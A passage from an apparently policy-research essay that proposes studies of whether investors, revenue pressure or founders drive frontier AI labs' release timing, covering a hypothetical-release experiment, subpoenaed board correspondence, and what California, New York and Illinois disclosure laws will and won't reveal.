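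Past decisions would be easy to use, but panelists who follow AI would recognize them. Using upcoming decisions would reduce this problem. For example, Anthropic will decide whether to keep, change or drop its experimental 14-day waiting period, and anyone could publish a prediction today. The panel would ideally see revenue forecasts and risk estimates, but the labs hold them. Without them, the panel's ranges would be wide, and it would have to discard many cases.

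### An experiment with invented decisions

Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing brings more confidence that a launch is safe. In real releases, the models with the most revenue at stake are often also the most capable and so the most dangerous, which makes it hard to tell whether an investor is reacting to the revenue or the danger. In an experiment, researchers can invent release decisions that vary the two independently.

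In one possible experiment, each participant might judge a dozen hypothetical releases. The participants would include venture partners who have published accelerationist views and partners who haven't, matched by the size and age of their funds. For each release, a computer would choose three values independently of one another: the revenue lost to a month's delay, the reduction in risk from a month's testing, and the harm an incident would do to people outside the lab. Nobody has collected these data yet.

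Researchers could use the answers to estimate the terms in the release formula from the theory of one lab's decision. Suppose a month's delay costs no revenue, an incident would cost the lab $50 billion and outsiders $300 billion, and an investor chooses to wait only when testing cuts the risk of an incident by more than 2 percentage points. If the investor ignores harm to others, the extra value they put on releasing a month earlier is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion. If they count that harm in full, it is 2% of $350 billion, or $7 billion. Doubling the harm to outsiders in some of the questions would show whether the investor counts it, because their answers would change only if they do.

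Researchers should measure beliefs about the size of the risk separately. The hypothetical questions should state the risk reduction as a fact that independent testers agree on, and the researchers could then ask participants what they think a typical month of testing really achieves. If an accelerationist answers the hypothetical questions like everyone else but thinks real tests are useless, the disagreement is only about evidence. An accelerationist who chooses to release even when delay costs the lab nothing and the danger is certain would be acting on a preference for speed.

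If all the investors responded alike to revenue and none would give up a useful test without getting something in return, the results would favor return pressure. To learn about founders, the researchers could give the same decisions to lab executives and attach an investor's recommendation to a random half of the decisions. If the executives ignored the recommendation, that would be evidence that founders act independently. If they followed it only when it came from someone whose money they needed, they would be deferring more because they needed capital than because they were persuaded.

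Of these studies, this experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect because it uses random assignment, but the choices it measures have no consequences for the participants. A partner may tell a researcher that safety comes first and tell a founder something else. The sample would also be small, because few people run accelerationist funds and a dozen answers from one partner, like a dozen releases from one lab, are not independent. The experiment could show that accelerationists want different things from other investors, which the belief explanation requires, but it could not show that any lab has given in to them.

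### Board papers and investor letters

Emails sometimes contain evidence of private conversations. Labs, investors and their law firms hold these emails, along with board minutes and side letters (private agreements between a company and one investor). The courts have already forced the release of some of these documents in *Musk v. OpenAI*. A legislative committee with subpoena powers could demand more, and Delaware law lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect some of a company's records.

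A committee could name a set of releases in advance, such as every major model in a three-year period, and ask for everything the lab and its investors wrote to each other in the 60 days before each one. It would then not have to rely on the exhibits that lawyers choose. The request should also cover releases that nobody complained about, because messages sent during a crisis are mostly about that crisis.

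Readers could then sort the reasons given in each message (revenue, rivals, danger or harm to the public from delay) with the investor's name blacked out. If accelerationist funds argued that delay would harm the public and the lab then moved its release to an earlier date, while neutral funds with similar stakes never raised the subject, that would be strong evidence for investor ideology. If both kinds of fund asked for the same release date because a funding round was coming, that would point to return pressure. If the founder had set the launch date in writing before any investor mentioned it, that would suggest the founder drove the decision, although the founder may have guessed what investors wanted.

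This is the only one of the five studies that can recover detailed evidence about decisions made years ago, and one clear document could settle a particular case. It is poorly suited to estimating how much investors matter on average, because courts only open the files of companies that have been sued, legal privilege protects advice from lawyers, and people who expect a subpoena talk by phone instead of putting things in writing.

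### What the disclosure laws will provide

Researchers can use legally required disclosures as well as lawsuits and volunteers. California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish information about new frontier models, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new or substantially modified model, a report giving the model's release date and summarizing the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act requires identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so it will add little new information about releases.

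| What a researcher needs | Where it will appear | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | State transparency reports | Yes |
| Date the model was ready for tests | Nowhere | No |
| Results of risk assessments | State transparency reports | In summary, with redactions |
| Changes to safety frameworks, with reasons | The lab's website, within 30 days | Yes |
| Risks from models used only inside the lab | Regular reports to state officials, normally every three months | No |
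| Revenue and total research spending | Filings by listed companies | Yes |
| Safety budget and share of computing power | Nowhere, unless a lab volunteers it | No |
| Private agreements with investors | A few filed contracts | Mostly no |

The rule about frameworks may prove the most useful. Stelling and colleagues complained that when a lab weakens a commitment without explaining why, outsiders can't tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Labs now have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Researchers will be able to compare the timing of these changes with that of funding rounds, though a lab is unlikely to disclose that a shareholder asked for a change.

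Nobody can calculate a testing window from the state reports without the date on which a model was ready. A model that a lab finished in March and released in May will look the same as one it finished nine days before launch. Models that stay inside the lab don't trigger a public report, although belief might matter most in decisions about them. California and New York receive summaries of the risks from these models, but both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. They also exempt reports of critical safety incidents. California will publish anonymized totals from 2027 and New York from 2028.

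The fuller requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mistral, which last disclosed revenue of a little over $400 million, might fall below that threshold, and a young lab with no product certainly would. Those are also the labs where investors have the most leverage.

New York will also collect the names of owners. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Anthropic went public six weeks before the law takes effect, so its filing doesn't have to name Amazon or Google, let alone Founders Fund. Even at a private lab, a fund that owns 2% won't appear, and the law doesn't clearly require the state to publish the lists.

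Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the same law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor with access to internal records could establish when testing began and ended. Researchers will be able to use those dates only if the published part of the audit includes them.

A lab that lists on a stock exchange has to report quarterly revenue, which helps researchers estimate how much a delayed release costs. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake, and an investor who hopes to influence management must also describe its plans. These disclosures are about as close as US law comes to a register of investors' intentions. But most venture funds' stakes in the largest labs are too small to trigger the rule, which also doesn't cover non-voting shares such as Anthropic's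 Class N stock.

Company accounts also report research spending as a single total, so a lab could halve its safety budget without the accounts showing it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that about 30% of the prospectus describes what shareholders might lose because of AI, while the filing doesn't count what everyone else might lose. In terms of the release formula, investors learn about the lab's own loss from an incident but not about the much larger loss to others. Chakravorti proposes a separate public risk statement that would say who checks the AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it serves the public, but Chakravorti finds that its disclosures describe effort more than results.

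Some of the gaps would be easy to close. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting or publication requirements, so officials might be able to ask for the date a model was ready without a new law. Both states also require labs to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so a court could still obtain them.

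Safety budgets would be harder to measure, because labs would first have to agree on what to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a lab could double its reported safety spending by reclassifying that work as safety. Regulators could start with a narrower measure, such as the computing power a lab uses for dangerous-capability tests before each release.
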